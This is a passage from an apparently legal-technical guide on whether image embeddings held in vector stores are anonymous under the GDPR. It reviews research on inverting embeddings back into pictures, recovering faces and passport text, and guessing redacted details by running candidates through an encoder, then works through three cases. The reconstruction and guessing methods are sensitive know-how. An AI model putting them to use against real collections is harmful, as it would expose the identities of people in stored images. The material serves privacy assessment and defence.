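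Lei and colleagues also trained a decoder on half of ImageNet and tested it on CLIP's last layer. Its structural similarity of 0.74 beat DRAG's, but its pictures differed more visually from the originals, scoring 0.36 against DRAG's 0.19 on a measure where lower is better. Starting DRAG from the decoder's output gave 0.73 and 0.17, nearly matching the decoder on the first measure and slightly beating DRAG alone on the second. A serious attacker would probably combine the two.

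Storing the patch embeddings in random order, without their positions, only partly protects the picture from being rebuilt. A small network trained to guess where each of CLIP's patch embeddings came from was right 21% of the time, compared with 0.5% by chance, and its guesses were on average 2.3 places off. The resulting pictures were worse than those rebuilt with the correct order, but some kept the main features of the originals.

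### Decoders for patch embeddings

Developers of image generators have since trained much better decoders for patch embeddings, though not for use in attacks. They want their generators to produce embeddings, which capture a picture's content well, and need a decoder to turn these into pixels. They call an unchanged encoder paired with a trained decoder a representation autoencoder.

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, trained decoders to rebuild pictures from the patch embeddings of three encoders and tested them on the ImageNet validation set. They scored the results with rFID, which compares the overall statistics of the rebuilt pictures with those of the originals. Lower is better, and 0 means the statistics are identical. MAE, an encoder that learns by filling in hidden parts of pictures, scored 0.16. DINOv2 scored 0.49, and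 SigLIP 2, an encoder trained on captioned pictures, scored 0.53. The autoencoder in Stable Diffusion scored 0.62, although its encoder was trained specifically so that pictures could be rebuilt.

Choosing a smaller DINOv2 model doesn't make pictures harder to rebuild. Zheng and colleagues got similar scores with ViT-S (0.52), ViT-B (0.49) and ViT-L (0.52). ViT-S keeps 384 numbers for each square, fewer than the square's 588 pixel values, but neighbouring pixels are similar enough for a decoder to recover the rest.

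Because rFID compares sets of pictures, a low score doesn't guarantee that each rebuilt picture resembles its own original. *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details* (Drexlin, Hense and Dippel, 2026) compared originals and rebuilt pictures pixel by pixel for 50,000 ImageNet pictures. The decoder received DINOv2's patch embeddings and four extra lists of numbers called register tokens. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the mean squared error was 0.0133, or a typical error of about 29 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. An error of that size is clearly visible when the two pictures are side by side, but it is far too small to hide what a picture shows.

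Without the register tokens, the decoder's pixel accuracy fell only slightly, from 19.7 to 19.5 decibels on the usual logarithmic scale. A controller who deletes the register tokens but keeps the patch embeddings therefore gains very little protection against reconstruction.

The decoders also work on unfamiliar pictures. Drexlin and colleagues applied theirs, without further training, to 36,500 photographs of places and 5,878 of objects that ImageNet doesn't include. The accuracy was 19.4 decibels for the places and 20.3 for the objects, about the same as on ImageNet. So an attacker doesn't necessarily need to train a decoder on pictures like those in the store, at least for ordinary photographs.

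Inversion takes modest resources. The decoder that Drexlin and colleagues trained has about 87 million weights, and they trained it on 1.28 million public pictures. They also compare it with a larger decoder for DINOv2's patch embeddings that its developers have already released. Someone who holds patch embeddings from that version of DINOv2 may be able to invert them by downloading the released decoder and writing a short program. Under Recital 26, a controller would find it hard to argue that inverting patch embeddings takes disproportionate effort.

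### Inverting a single global embedding

There is less evidence on global embeddings. Gui, Schusterbauer and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test in *Adapting Self-Supervised Representations as a Latent Space for Efficient Generation*. They trained a generator to rebuild pictures from the class token alone, a list of 768 numbers. When they left the encoder as its developers had released it, the generator rebuilt the pictures poorly. The paper shows this with examples but gives no scores.

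Gui and colleagues then trained one small part of the encoder, the starting value of the class token, together with the generator, and left the rest of the encoder unchanged. The resulting 768 numbers were enough to rebuild pictures faithfully, with an rFID of 1.85. That is worse than the 0.49 that Zheng and colleagues reached with DINOv2's patch embeddings, but good for a list 256 times shorter. Gui and colleagues say the adjustment works with DINOv2, CLIP and MAE.

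This repeats, on modern encoders, what Dosovitskiy and Brox had found with AlexNet. A few hundred numbers are enough to hold a recognisable picture, so a controller can't rely on the short length of a global embedding to prevent reconstruction. To the extent that an ordinary global embedding protects the picture, it does so because its encoder wasn't trained to keep the details. Global embeddings from an encoder adjusted to allow reconstruction need testing as if they were compressed pictures. Adjusting the encoder can't add details to embeddings it has already computed.

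Generators can also make pictures from a single CLIP embedding of 512 numbers. Gui and colleagues describe the results as variations of the original. They suspect that CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, keeps the general content and loses exact positions. Given the embedding of a photograph of a woman in a red coat on a park bench, a generator might make a picture of another woman in a red coat on another bench. Similarly, the rough pictures that Chen, Xu and colleagues generated from converted embeddings preserved the type of scene but not the details.

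DINOv2's four register tokens fall between a global embedding and a full set of patch embeddings in size, with 3,072 numbers in total for the ViT-B model. Drexlin and colleagues trained a decoder on these tokens alone. It partly recovered the colours and textures of grass and clouds but lost much of the shape and position of objects. They chose the main examples after looking at the results and give no scores, so this shows only what kind of information the registers hold.

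A search-based method can also fail. *Readout Representation* (2025) generated candidates with an untrained network, adjusted separately for each picture. The method produced reconstructions from features of the largest DINOv2, layer by layer, but with CLIP it often returned a single flat colour. Lei and colleagues rebuilt recognisable pictures from another version of CLIP, so the flat colours probably reflect a weakness of the method. If a controller tries inversion only once and it fails, that doesn't show that the embeddings can't be inverted.

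#### Why text embeddings are different

Text can already be rebuilt from a single embedding. Elaasar and Lopes (2026) tested three text encoders in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, using passages of 60 to 80 characters, 800 in each of five categories. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, their method recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general ones exactly, ignoring capitalization and spaces at the ends.

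These results for text don't carry over to pictures. A 70-character passage takes up about 70 bytes and its text-embedding-3-small embedding takes up 6,144, which is ample room to keep every letter. A picture takes up 150,528 bytes and its ViT-L global embedding only 4,096. The Bavarian commissioner's concern about rebuilding the contents of a vector store is therefore well founded for short texts and for pictures stored as patch embeddings, but so far weakly supported for pictures stored only as global embeddings.

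### Whether faces survive

Lei and colleagues included ten face portraits in their test, and DRAG rebuilt them from patch embeddings about as well as an older method that uses a generator trained only on faces. They scored the results by general similarity to the original pictures, but did not check whether a face recognition program would match the rebuilt portraits to the right people.

The tests of representation autoencoders don't show whether a person in a rebuilt picture would still be recognisable. They use ImageNet, which was built for recognising objects and contains people mostly by chance. rFID is also a poor guide to identity, because it compares statistics over the whole set of pictures, and these would barely change if a decoder gave every person a different but equally realistic face. A small pixel error is better evidence, but it is averaged over the whole picture, so it can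 hide errors in a face, where small differences in proportions affect who the person looks like.

For a portrait that fills the frame, the patch embeddings probably contain enough to recognise the person, because they hold about 1.7 numbers for every pixel value and decoders recover details finer than the shape of a nose. The face on an identity document is much smaller. A passport page is 125 millimetres wide, and its photograph is about 35 by 45 millimetres. If the page is scaled to 224 pixels wide, the photograph covers about 63 by 81 pixels, or about 26 patches. Even a perfect inversion would produce a coarse face, because no method can reliably recover detail that the encoder never received.

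George and colleagues' low matching rate with DINOv2 is an indirect hint that its global embeddings don't contain enough information to redraw a face accurately. If they did, they would probably match photographs of the same person more often. However, the add-on used for matching was simple, and an inversion method might extract identity information that it couldn't. No known published test rebuilds faces from unmodified DINOv2 global embeddings and checks the results with face recognition.

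### Whether readable text survives

Names, dates of birth and document numbers identify people more directly than faces, and the best evidence on whether they can be rebuilt comes from patch embeddings of SigLIP 2. In *Scaling Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Tong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained decoders on different mixtures of pictures and tested them on pictures of rendered text. A decoder trained only on ImageNet couldn't reproduce the fine shapes of letters and had an rFID of 2.64 (lower is better). Training with 64 million pictures from the web and an image generator reduced the rFID to 2.41, and adding about 9 million pictures of text reduced it to 1.62.

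The encoder stayed the same throughout this experiment, and so did the embeddings. They must already have contained the letter shapes when the first decoder failed, but that decoder had too little training to draw them. An attacker who wanted to read passports would train a decoder on pictures of passports, so a controller who tests with a decoder for ordinary photographs will underestimate what that attacker could read.

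Tong and colleagues got a still better score on text, 1.37, with WebSSL-DINO, an encoder that, like DINOv2, learns from pictures without captions. DINOv2's patch embeddings therefore probably keep letter shapes too, although Tong and colleagues didn't test DINOv2. The autoencoder of the image generator FLUX got a better score, 0.64, so the embeddings of both encoders are missing some detail. Tong and colleagues didn't count correct letters, so these scores don't measure how many words a person could read in the rebuilt pictures.

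Letter size also limits what text can be recovered. The machine-readable zone of a passport has 44 characters per line, spaced 2.54 millimetres apart. When the page is scaled to a width of 224 pixels, each character gets about 4.6 pixels, which is barely legible even before the picture is embedded. At 518 pixels, each character gets 10.5 pixels, which is easy to read, and DINOv2 produces 1,369 patch embeddings instead of 256. A controller should therefore record the size at which its encoder received the pictures. Systems that cut a page into tiles and embed each separately give each character even more pixels.

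Global embeddings leave little room for text in general, but the size argument compares the embedding with the whole picture. An attacker who knows the model of passport already has most of the picture and lacks only the portrait and a few dozen characters. An embedding of 1,024 numbers could easily be enough to distinguish between the possibilities. The attacker could print candidate details onto a blank template, run each version through the encoder and see which result is closest to the stored embedding. A century has only about 36,500 possible dates of birth, so a computer could try them all quickly.

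Such guessing would work only if changing one date moves the embedding more than the unknown portrait, a slight tilt of the scan or a different scanner does. Chen and colleagues found that the encoder relies largely on page layout, which suggests that the guessing might fail. Nobody seems to have tested this on identity documents, with either the public DINOv2 or the encoders trained on the police office's own scans. Guessing may work better on the office's encoders, because an encoder trained mostly on identity documents has to tell apart pictures with the same layout and may have learned to use details that a general encoder ignores.

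### Running the test on a real collection

A controller that still has the original pictures can test inversion under better conditions than an outside attacker would have. It can train a decoder on pairs of its own pictures and embeddings, then test it on people whose pictures were not used in training. If the training and test sets contain different pictures of the same person, the decoder may reproduce a face it learned in training, and the test will overstate the risk.

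For patch embeddings from a public encoder, the quickest first test is to run a ready-made decoder. If its pictures are recognisable, inversion works and the controller needs no further test. If they aren't, the controller can next try a decoder trained on similar pictures, including documents if the collection has any, and a DRAG-style search that starts from the decoder's output. For global embeddings, the controller has to train its own decoder or generator, as Gui and colleagues did.

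General similarity scores are not enough to decide whether someone could identify a person from a rebuilt picture. For faces, the controller can run the face recognition model ArcFace on the rebuilt pictures and count how many match a different photograph of the same person at a fixed false match rate. For documents, it can run text recognition software and count how many names and numbers come back completely correct. Running the same tests on the originals, scaled to the encoder's input size, shows the best result any inversion could reach.

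A controller that has already deleted its pictures can't train a reconstruction model on them and their embeddings, but it can train one on similar pictures, such as specimen passports or public portraits, using the same encoder and picture size. The result is less certain because these pictures may be easier or harder to rebuild than the deleted ones, so it is better to run the test before deleting anything.

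The result also needs a date, because reconstruction methods improve. In Lei and colleagues' experiment, a search method from 2019 reached a structural similarity of 0.44 on embeddings from DINOv2's last layer, and DRAG, from 2025, reached 0.76 on the same embeddings. A controller that had tested them with the older method would have had to revise its assessment even though its stored data hadn't changed.

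## Deciding from the test results, with three worked cases

After running its matching and inversion tests, a controller has a set of percentages and some rebuilt pictures, and still has to decide whether its embeddings are anonymous. The EDPB's guidelines give two ways to decide. Under the simplified approach, the controller checks whether anyone could identify the people concerned. Under the contextual approach, it checks this separately for each party that could get hold of the data.

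### The simplified and the contextual approach

Under the simplified approach, the controller ignores differences between parties and imagines a single searcher who has the embeddings, the encoder and any photograph or register that somebody could reasonably obtain. If that searcher cannot identify anyone, the data are anonymous and the assessment ends.

Embeddings of portraits will rarely pass, because somebody usually still has a copy of the portrait that would match exactly. The simplified approach therefore puts almost any collection of portrait embeddings under the GDPR, even if the encoder is poor at recognising faces. A controller can accept that result, but will then protect some data more strictly than the law requires. The EDPB stresses that the simplified approach is not a second legal standard. A complainant can't prove that data are personal just by showing that they fail it,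 because the data might still be anonymous for the parties that matter.

The contextual approach follows the legal test and takes more work. William Fry's *The EDPB's Anonymisation Standard* (2026) breaks it down into questions about each party: whether it has access to the data, what other data it could obtain, what technology it has, and whether it is reasonably likely to use them. The main danger is overlooking a relevant fact. For example, a controller that doesn't know a recipient also runs a photo archive will wrongly conclude that the recipient has nothing to compare the embeddings with.

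The EDPB recommends safety margins for this reason, and expects AI agents to make identification techniques cheaper and scattered information easier to gather. A sensible margin for embeddings is to assume that every party can get a public encoder and a decoder for it. The only remaining question is then who can get the embeddings and the pictures to compare them with.

The guidelines are slightly inconsistent about theft. They treat access to well-secured data as a likely means only for authorised users. Yet the research institute in the patient table example has state-of-the-art security and still takes hackers and accidental recipients into account, because data may leak over a long period. A controller that keeps face embeddings should do the same, since a thief could search them using photographs from the web.

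The EDPB suggests starting with the simplified approach, then using the contextual one for any technique that worked. Stephenson Harwood considers the simplified approach easier to defend for organisations that hold sensitive data or can't tell what recipients are able to do. Lewis Silkin (2026) also recommends it for low-risk data, where a detailed analysis wastes time.

Digidata's *Anonymisation After SRB* welcomes the contextual approach but calls the guidelines "a good legal map but a poor engineering standard". It also objects that the long list of possible attackers pushes controllers towards the worst case. Both criticisms are fair for embeddings, since the guidelines don't specify which inversion method a controller should try or how many people to test.

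### When a criterion fails

Every store of embeddings fails No Record Isolation, because nearly every embedding is unique. According to PPC Land, the controller then tests whether the unique records let a relevant party single out a person, given the other information that party could reasonably get. For unlabeled embeddings, this leads to the matching test, because the numbers are meaningless without something to compare them with.

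If a collection fails No Linkage, the controller looks at what the link adds. A link to a dataset with names makes the data personal. Otherwise, the controller joins the two records and applies all three criteria to the result. Suppose an embedding from a clinic's store matches a picture in an unlabelled portrait archive. The joined record has a diagnosis and a face, and anyone can upload the picture to a search engine, so the joined record fails as well. Most links from an embedding to a clear picture of a face will produce a joined record that fails.

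If the embeddings fail No Inference, the controller has less left to examine, because the conclusion already concerns an identifiable person. But if the controller used the simplified approach, it can still ask which parties have the information needed to draw that conclusion.

Fritz and Pfleger (2026) point out that the controller has to consider false matches, missed matches and the precision of the result. A search identifies a person if it is right often enough for someone to act on the result, even without certainty, but not if it returns several candidates and gives no reason to prefer one.

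An annex to the guidelines presents one possible order of work as a flowchart. Adapted to embeddings, the assessment could run as follows:

1. Look for anything that makes a test unnecessary, such as a surname in a file name, a case number that leads to a named file, or a system whose purpose is to recognise people.
2. Run the matching and inversion tests with everything a searcher could reasonably have.
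3. For each test that succeeds, list the parties that could get the embeddings, including by theft or from a recipient, and what each would still lack.
4. Decide whether the result is reliable enough for any of them to distinguish one person from others and treat that person differently.
5. Record the assumptions, the date and the events that would reopen the question.

### Recovered and invented detail

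Inversion results need one more check before step 4, because an image generator can get details right without taking them from the embedding. When it rebuilds a passport photograph, it will draw two eyes and a neutral expression whatever the embedding contains, and both will usually be correct because nearly all passport photographs have them.

Under the EDPB's test for inference, a conclusion about a person counts against anonymity only if it relies on that person's own record. Ideally the controller traces how the conclusion was reached, but this is hardly possible with a generator that has hundreds of millions of weights. The controller can instead compare two versions of the data. Let *D* be the original collection, *D*′ the same collection without anything about John Smith, and *A* the process meant to anonymise it. If someone can infer a fact about John Smith equally well from *A*(*D*)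 and *A*(*D*′), the inference draws on the population at large.

For embeddings, *A* is the encoder and *A*(*D*′) is the store with one entry missing. Nobody can invert a missing entry, so the experiment needs a stand-in that shows what an attacker would have drawn for John Smith anyway. A suitable stand-in is the embedding of another person in the same collection who shares whatever the attacker already knows about him, for example his sex, his approximate age and the model of his passport. The controller then

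1. sets aside people whose pictures were not used to train the decoder or generator,
2. rebuilds each person's picture from the real embedding,
3. rebuilds it again from the stand-in's embedding, starting from the same random noise,
4. compares both results with the person's real photograph, using face recognition for the face and text recognition for names and numbers, and
5. repeats the procedure with different noise.

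Suppose the test covers 1,000 people, 300 of whom wear glasses. With the real embeddings, the rebuilt picture is right about glasses for 930 people. With embeddings from other people chosen at random, it would be right for about 580, because two random people either both wear glasses or both don't 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58% of the time. The other 350 correct answers come from the real embeddings. The picture might correctly show a neutral expression for 990 people with either set, in which case the real embeddings add nothing about expression.

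Suppose also that face recognition matches 40 of the portraits rebuilt from real embeddings to the right person, but only one of the portraits rebuilt from stand-ins. The embeddings then reveal some people's identity, even though the attack failed for the other 960. The EDPB says a technique can succeed even if it works on only one person in a large dataset. The controller would have to check whether a searcher could tell the 40 good portraits from the rest, for instance by their matching scores.

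Repeating the test with different noise exposes invented details that change between runs, but not those the generator adds every time. If it gives everybody dark hair, for example, only the stand-in shows that the hair has nothing to do with the person.

Some of the detail a generator adds is correct. Lei and colleagues showed this for their general-purpose generator by comparing it with a bedrooms-only one. An embedding might narrow a surname down to a few spellings, and the generator might pick the right one because it has learned which names are common. If the name is right with the real embedding and wrong with the stand-in, it counts as recovered, even though the generator helped choose the spelling.

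If the original collection no longer exists, the EDPB also accepts evidence that the conclusion could have come from general knowledge. According to a footnote, the question is whether the data change what someone believes about the person enough for an action to depend on it. A controller could also run the experiment on public pictures with the same encoder, though the result would be less certain.

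### Case A: unnamed face embeddings and the same encoder

A chain of gyms uses ArcFace to recognise members at its doors. It has deleted the names, photographs and visit records of 20,000 former members but kept one face embedding of each person to tune the system. Assume that the embeddings have no labels, that the chain decides for itself what to do with them, and that ArcFace finds 80% of people at a false match rate of one in a million.

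When a former member comes back, the door camera photographs her and the encoder computes the photograph's embedding. A search of the 20,000 old entries produces 0.02 false matches on average, so a match is right about 98% of the time (0.80 / 0.82). Even if only one visitor in ten is a former member, four matches in five are right. The chain can tell that this visitor is entry 4,107 and offer her a discount or turn her away without knowing her name.

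The embeddings are personal data for the chain, even if it never searches the old entries at its doors. It has the embeddings, the encoder and a camera, so it could start searching them with little effort. The embeddings are also biometric data under Article 4(14), though the prohibition in Article 9 depends on whether the chain uses them to identify people.

### Case B: redacted identity documents with case numbers

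An office that checks identity documents computes a global DINOv2 embedding of 1,024 numbers from each scan, scaled to 224 pixels, and then blanks out the personal details on the scan. It keeps 30,000 redacted scans, each with a case number and the embedding of the unredacted version. Staff can open the case file and read the holder's name.

The case numbers make these embeddings personal data for the office, so no test is needed. Redacting the scan changes neither the embedding nor its link to the file. The Italian data protection authority fined IQVIA's Italian company €7 million on 23 September 2026 for unlawfully processing patients' health data, although the names had been removed. Rock Consultancy's *Italian Regulator Fines IQVIA €7 Million* (2026) concludes that data protection law applies in full if someone can still single out a person.

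The question is harder if the office destroys the case files and deletes the numbers but keeps each redacted scan together with its embedding. A copy of the unredacted scan in a prosecutor's file or an old backup would still match the embedding exactly. A new scan of the same passport might be hard to tell apart from scans of thousands of other passports of the same model, and only a test can show whether it is.

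The redacted scan also makes it easier for an attacker to guess the hidden details by running candidate versions through the encoder. Unlike a blank passport template, the scan shows the tilt and scanner traces, so the attacker only has to fill in the black boxes.

The office can try this attack on open cases, while it still has the unredacted scans. The stand-in can be the embedding of another passport of the same model. If the correct date of birth ranks higher with the real embedding than with the stand-in, the embedding reveals information the black box was supposed to hide. Until the office has a reassuring result, it can't show that the embeddings are anonymous and should treat them as personal data. Patch embeddings of larger scans would be even harder to defend as anonymous, because decoders may be able to recover legible text from them.

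### Case C: street scenes sent to an independent recipient

A mapping company computes a global embedding of 1,024 numbers for each of 200,000 street photographs and sends the embeddings to a university that wants to test methods for grouping data. The university decides for itself how to use them. It receives them in random order, without the photographs, their locations or times, or the name of the encoder.

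We assume that the company has never published the photographs, that each covers about ten metres of street, and that the company has left out every picture with someone close to the camera. The last assumption matters because anonymity has to hold for everyone in the collection.

When 224 pixels span ten metres, a face is about four pixels wide and a standard European number plate about twelve. The encoder never received a recognisable face or a legible plate, so no inversion method can recover one. If a rebuilt picture shows a sharp face, the generator added detail that was not in the input.

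Matching requires the encoder and a picture. The university might guess that the embeddings come from DINOv2, but it has no picture from the collection to confirm the guess. Someone else's photograph of the same street might help it identify the place, but not the people who were there. On these assumptions, the embeddings are anonymous for the university.

The company still has the photographs and can match each embedding to its photograph, so not all of the embeddings are anonymous for it. If the full-size photograph shows an identifiable person, the company should treat the embedding as personal data and needs a legal ground for sharing it.

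The university's position also depends on information that neither party holds. Chatzitheodorou (2026), in *It's all 'relative'*, describes a hospital that sends genomes without names to an independent institute. A patient may be identifiable through a relative's genetic information that neither the hospital nor the institute has. The equivalent in the street case would be a copy of the photographs held by a third party, such as the contractor who took them. If the university is likely to publish the embeddings alongside a paper, and the contractor could match them to the photographs, the embeddings are personal data for the company's transfer too.

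The company could forbid publication by contract, but under the guidelines a contract can only support technical measures. The EDPB appears to have been more lenient about the search data that Google has to share with rival search engines. Rijo (2026), in *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says*, reports that the board accepted anonymisation backed by contracts for click data it called highly unique.

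In her letter to the Commission, Anu Talus (2026), who chairs the board, commented on measures that it can make binding under the Digital Markets Act. She warned that the same measures might not be enough for anonymisation in other circumstances. The mapping company has no binding measures of this kind behind its contract, so it has to rely mainly on what it left out of the file.

### What would change the conclusions

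| Event | A: gym members | B: identity documents | C: street scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The embeddings leak | Personal for the chain, and for thieves who can search with photographs from the web | Personal for the office. A thief without the case files can still try guessing the hidden details if the redacted scans leak too | Anonymous for a thief who has no copy of the photographs |
| A better inversion method appears | Still personal, and a leak could do more harm | Still personal. If the case files are gone, the method could make the embeddings identifiable again | Anonymous, because the faces were too small to begin with |
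| The holder gets the encoder | No change, as the chain has it | No change, as the office has it | Anonymous until the university also gets the photographs |

In the street case, whether the embeddings are personal data depends more on who can get the photographs than on the encoder. If the company publishes the photographs or hackers steal them, the university can run them through DINOv2 and find an exact match for each embedding. Any embedding that matches a photograph of a recognisable person then becomes personal data for the university, although the university has changed nothing.

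The gym chain could delete its encoder and try to argue that its embeddings are no longer personal data. That wouldn't help with ArcFace, which it can download again. A firm that had trained its own encoder, kept it secret and destroyed every copy would have a better argument, provided it also had no pictures matched to their embeddings, which it could use to work out a conversion to another encoder.

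PPC Land notes that a controller whose anonymisation turns out to have failed is accountable for the whole period in which it wrongly treated the data as anonymous. If identification became likely only later, the data are personal from then on. A dated record of the tests helps show which happened.

The guidelines recommend periodic reassessment but, as Digidata complains, don't specify how often or who is responsible once the data have been passed on. Controllers can set their own triggers, such as the release of a decoder for their encoder, a leak of pictures or encoder weights, or a new recipient. The consultation closed on 30 October, and Freshfields expects in *Anonymous or not?* (2026) that the final text will keep the essence of the draft, so work done under the draft is unlikely to be wasted.

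### Common mistakes

A controller that tests only reconstruction can miss matching, which is the easier attack. The gym chain can recognise a former member without rebuilding a picture, as World could with its iris codes. Matching may still work when the reconstruction is blurred.

Testing with only one's own attack is risky because a poor attack makes the embeddings look safe, as Tong and colleagues' first decoder did with pictures of text. Running the attack on something known to be invertible, such as patch embeddings from the same encoder, is a useful check. If it fails there too, the attack is probably at fault. It also helps to have someone with no stake in keeping the embeddings try to invert them.

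Controllers sometimes rely on the argument that nobody would want to identify the people in a collection, despite the EDPB's warning about such arguments. Outside circumstances can force an organisation to identify someone, and identification can also happen by accident, as when an archivist looking for duplicate pictures notices that two entries show the same patient.

The British data protection authority has a more practical test, which Lewis Silkin explains is based on a "motivated intruder", a determined person with access to public resources. The EDPB's guidelines don't include this test, but a controller can apply it to embeddings by giving a colleague the stored numbers, a public encoder and an internet connection, and asking them to find a name.

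## Keeping embeddings as personal data, and what follows for models trained on them

A controller that finds its embeddings are personal data may keep them if it meets the GDPR's duties, as it would for a list of names and addresses. This applies to both the gym chain with 20,000 face embeddings of former members and the office with 30,000 redacted identity documents. Some duties are harder to meet for unlabelled embeddings than for an address list. The controller also has to consider any model it has trained on the embeddings.

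### What the controller has to do

Keeping the embeddings requires one of the legal grounds in Article 6(1), such as consent, a task laid down by law or the controller's legitimate interests. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) is about AI models, but its test for legitimate interests applies to any personal data. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. The processing must be necessary for that interest, with no less intrusive way to achieve it. The interests of the people concerned must not outweigh it, which depends partly on what they could reasonably expect.

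The gym chain would probably fail the necessity test for legitimate interests. Tuning a door system is a real interest, but the chain could do it with the embeddings of current members who have agreed. Former members are also unlikely to expect their old gym to keep a description of their face. If the chain used the embeddings to recognise people, it would also need an Article 9 exception, which in practice means explicit consent. A public authority can't rely on legitimate interests for its official tasks, so the office may need a law that gives it the task of comparing documents.

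Hospitals need an Article 9 exception to process health data in any case. The EDPB cites a 2023 CJEU judgment, which held that when a controller collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, Article 9's prohibition covers the whole set unless an exception applies. A clinic can't easily separate the signs of a skin disease from the rest of an embedding, so it should assume the whole embedding is health data.

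The controller also has to set a retention period that ends when the purpose does, although Article 5(1)(e) allows longer periods for public archives, research and statistics. Deleting the pictures doesn't extend the period for the embeddings. Switching to a new encoder may end that period, because the old embeddings no longer match new queries and the controller usually has no reason to keep them. According to the EDPB's anonymisation guidelines, making an anonymous copy while keeping the original counts as anonymisation but does not contribute to storage limitation.

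Under Articles 13 and 14, the controller has to tell people what it does with their data, on what legal basis, and how long it keeps the data. A notice that mentions only photographs is incomplete. The organisation should also explain that it computes a list of numbers from each photograph, which lets it find similar ones, and when it deletes the list. An organisation that got the pictures from someone else does not have to notify people individually if that would take disproportionate effort, but the EDPB interprets this exception strictly.

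Article 35 requires an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk, and lists large-scale processing of biometric or health data as an example. The matching and inversion tests provide much of the material for this assessment. If the risk stays high despite protective measures, the controller has to consult the data protection authority before processing starts.

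If someone steals the embeddings, the controller must notify the authority within 72 hours of learning of it, unless a risk to people is unlikely. If the risk is high, the controller must also tell the people affected. The risk will usually be high for face embeddings, since people can't change their faces and the thief can go on using the encoder that produced the embeddings. The gym chain no longer knows its former members' names, so it would have to make a public announcement, which Article 34 allows when contacting each person would take disproportionate effort.

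These duties apply even if the aim from the start is to produce anonymous embeddings, because anonymising personal data is itself processing. The Privacy Partnership Podcast calls this "the processing trap" and adds that anonymising may also need an exception under Article 9. A clinic that turns patient photographs into embeddings and then deletes the photographs processes health data in doing so, even if nobody could identify a patient from the embeddings.

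### Finding one person in a store without names

Suppose a former member asks the gym chain for a copy of her data. The chain has one month to answer, or up to three for complex requests, but none of its 20,000 entries includes a name.

Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a controller whose purpose doesn't require it to identify people need not keep or collect extra information just to comply with the GDPR. If it can show that it can't identify a person making a request, it has to tell them so where possible, and the rights in Articles 15 to 20, which include access, correction and erasure, don't apply unless the person supplies information that makes identification possible. The right to object, in Article 21, still applies. Article 11 doesn't make the data anonymous, so the controller still needs a legal ground, security measures and a retention period.

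For embeddings, the extra information is a photograph. The controller could proceed as follows:

1. Check who is asking and that the photograph shows them. Otherwise anyone could use a clinic's access procedure to find out whether a neighbour had been a patient.
2. Ask for a copy of the picture the organisation once held, which is the easiest to match with any encoder.
3. Failing that, use a new photograph and narrow the search with any dates or places stored beside the entries.
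4. Delete the photograph and its embedding after the search.

When matching a new photograph, the controller has to choose how strict the match should be, and the best choice depends on the request. For an access request, the threshold should be strict, because a false match could disclose a stranger's data, such as a diagnosis at a clinic. If ArcFace finds 80% of people at a false match rate of one in a million, as assumed earlier, the gym chain would find four in five former members and almost never pick a stranger.

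A looser threshold makes more sense for erasure from a collection used only for tuning. At a false match rate of one in 10,000, ArcFace found about 94% of the celebrities in George and colleagues' test. If it did as well here, deleting every match would remove the right entry about 94% of the time, along with two strangers' embeddings on average. The chain can easily spare two entries, but an archive that needs every record can't delete this freely.

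With DINOv2, the search would nearly always fail, because the model found only about 5% of people from a different photograph. The controller can fairly say it can't identify the person from that photograph, but should add that the original picture might work.

The search also raises a legal problem that Article 11 doesn't address. Comparing a face with 20,000 stored face embeddings to find its owner is biometric identification, and the requester can consent for herself but not for the other 19,999 people. BayLDA objected to World's stored iris codes partly because users had not agreed to later comparisons. It would be odd if data protection law blocked a search that someone needs to exercise her rights, but no authority is known to have settled the point.

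When the controller finds the entry, it should hand over more than the numbers, since Article 12 requires an intelligible answer. A useful reply would name the encoder, state when and for what purpose the organisation computed the embedding, and include everything stored with it.

The Datenschutzkonferenz believes operators can usually meet such requests in a vector store. This is realistic when each entry is stored with a readable passage of text, but much less so when the pictures are gone and the entries have no labels.

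### Why deleting the picture is not enough

Article 17 gives people a right to have their personal data erased, whatever form the data take. If a visitor asks a museum to erase her data, and it deletes her portrait but keeps the portrait's embedding, it has met only part of her request if the embedding is personal data. She could show that the museum still has the embedding by asking it to search with her own copy of the portrait.

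Copies can also survive in backups, in exports for testing, and in the compressed codes that large search indexes use. Some vector stores only mark an entry as deleted and remove the numbers later, during maintenance. The controller must pass the request on to anyone who received the embeddings, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Article 17 has exceptions, such as for legal claims and for research that erasure would seriously impair, but each covers a particular purpose, not embeddings in general.

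A controller might offer to anonymise the embedding instead of deleting it. The EDPB's guidelines leave open whether anonymisation satisfies a legal duty to erase, so deletion is safer.

The simplest safeguard is a random number that links each picture to its embedding, so that deleting one deletes the other. A controller that accepts its embeddings are personal data loses little by keeping this link, as long as it stores the link securely. Article 11 doesn't require the link, but searching with a photograph instead can miss the embedding.

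### The store, the encoder and the classifier

Organisations often train a classifier on their embeddings, for example a small network that estimates whether a patient has psoriasis from the embedding of a skin photograph. The stored embeddings, the encoder and the classifier can each contain personal data, but usually about different people.

| | Whose data it may contain | What to test | How to remove one person |
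|---|---|---|---|
| Stored embeddings | People in the controller's own pictures | Whether someone can match an entry to a person or rebuild the picture | Delete the entry |
| Encoder | People in the pictures its developer trained it on | Whether someone can extract those pictures from the encoder | Retrain the encoder, which is very expensive |
| Classifier | People whose embeddings the controller trained it on | Whether someone can recover the embeddings from the classifier | Retrain the classifier, often within minutes |

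Running a patient's photograph through DINOv2 doesn't change DINOv2, so the encoder contains nothing about the clinic's patients, and publishing the clinic's embeddings reveals nothing about the people in DINOv2's training pictures. This separation doesn't hold when an organisation trains an encoder on its own collection. The encoder that Eberhardinger and colleagues trained on the police office's scans could contain details from identity documents even if the office deleted every scan and embedding.

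### When a trained model is anonymous

The EDPB adopted Opinion 28/2024 in December 2024, after the Irish data protection authority asked whether a model trained on personal data always counts as anonymous. The EDPB answered that it doesn't, and that authorities have to decide case by case. A model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, may look nothing like the training data but still contain information that someone can extract.

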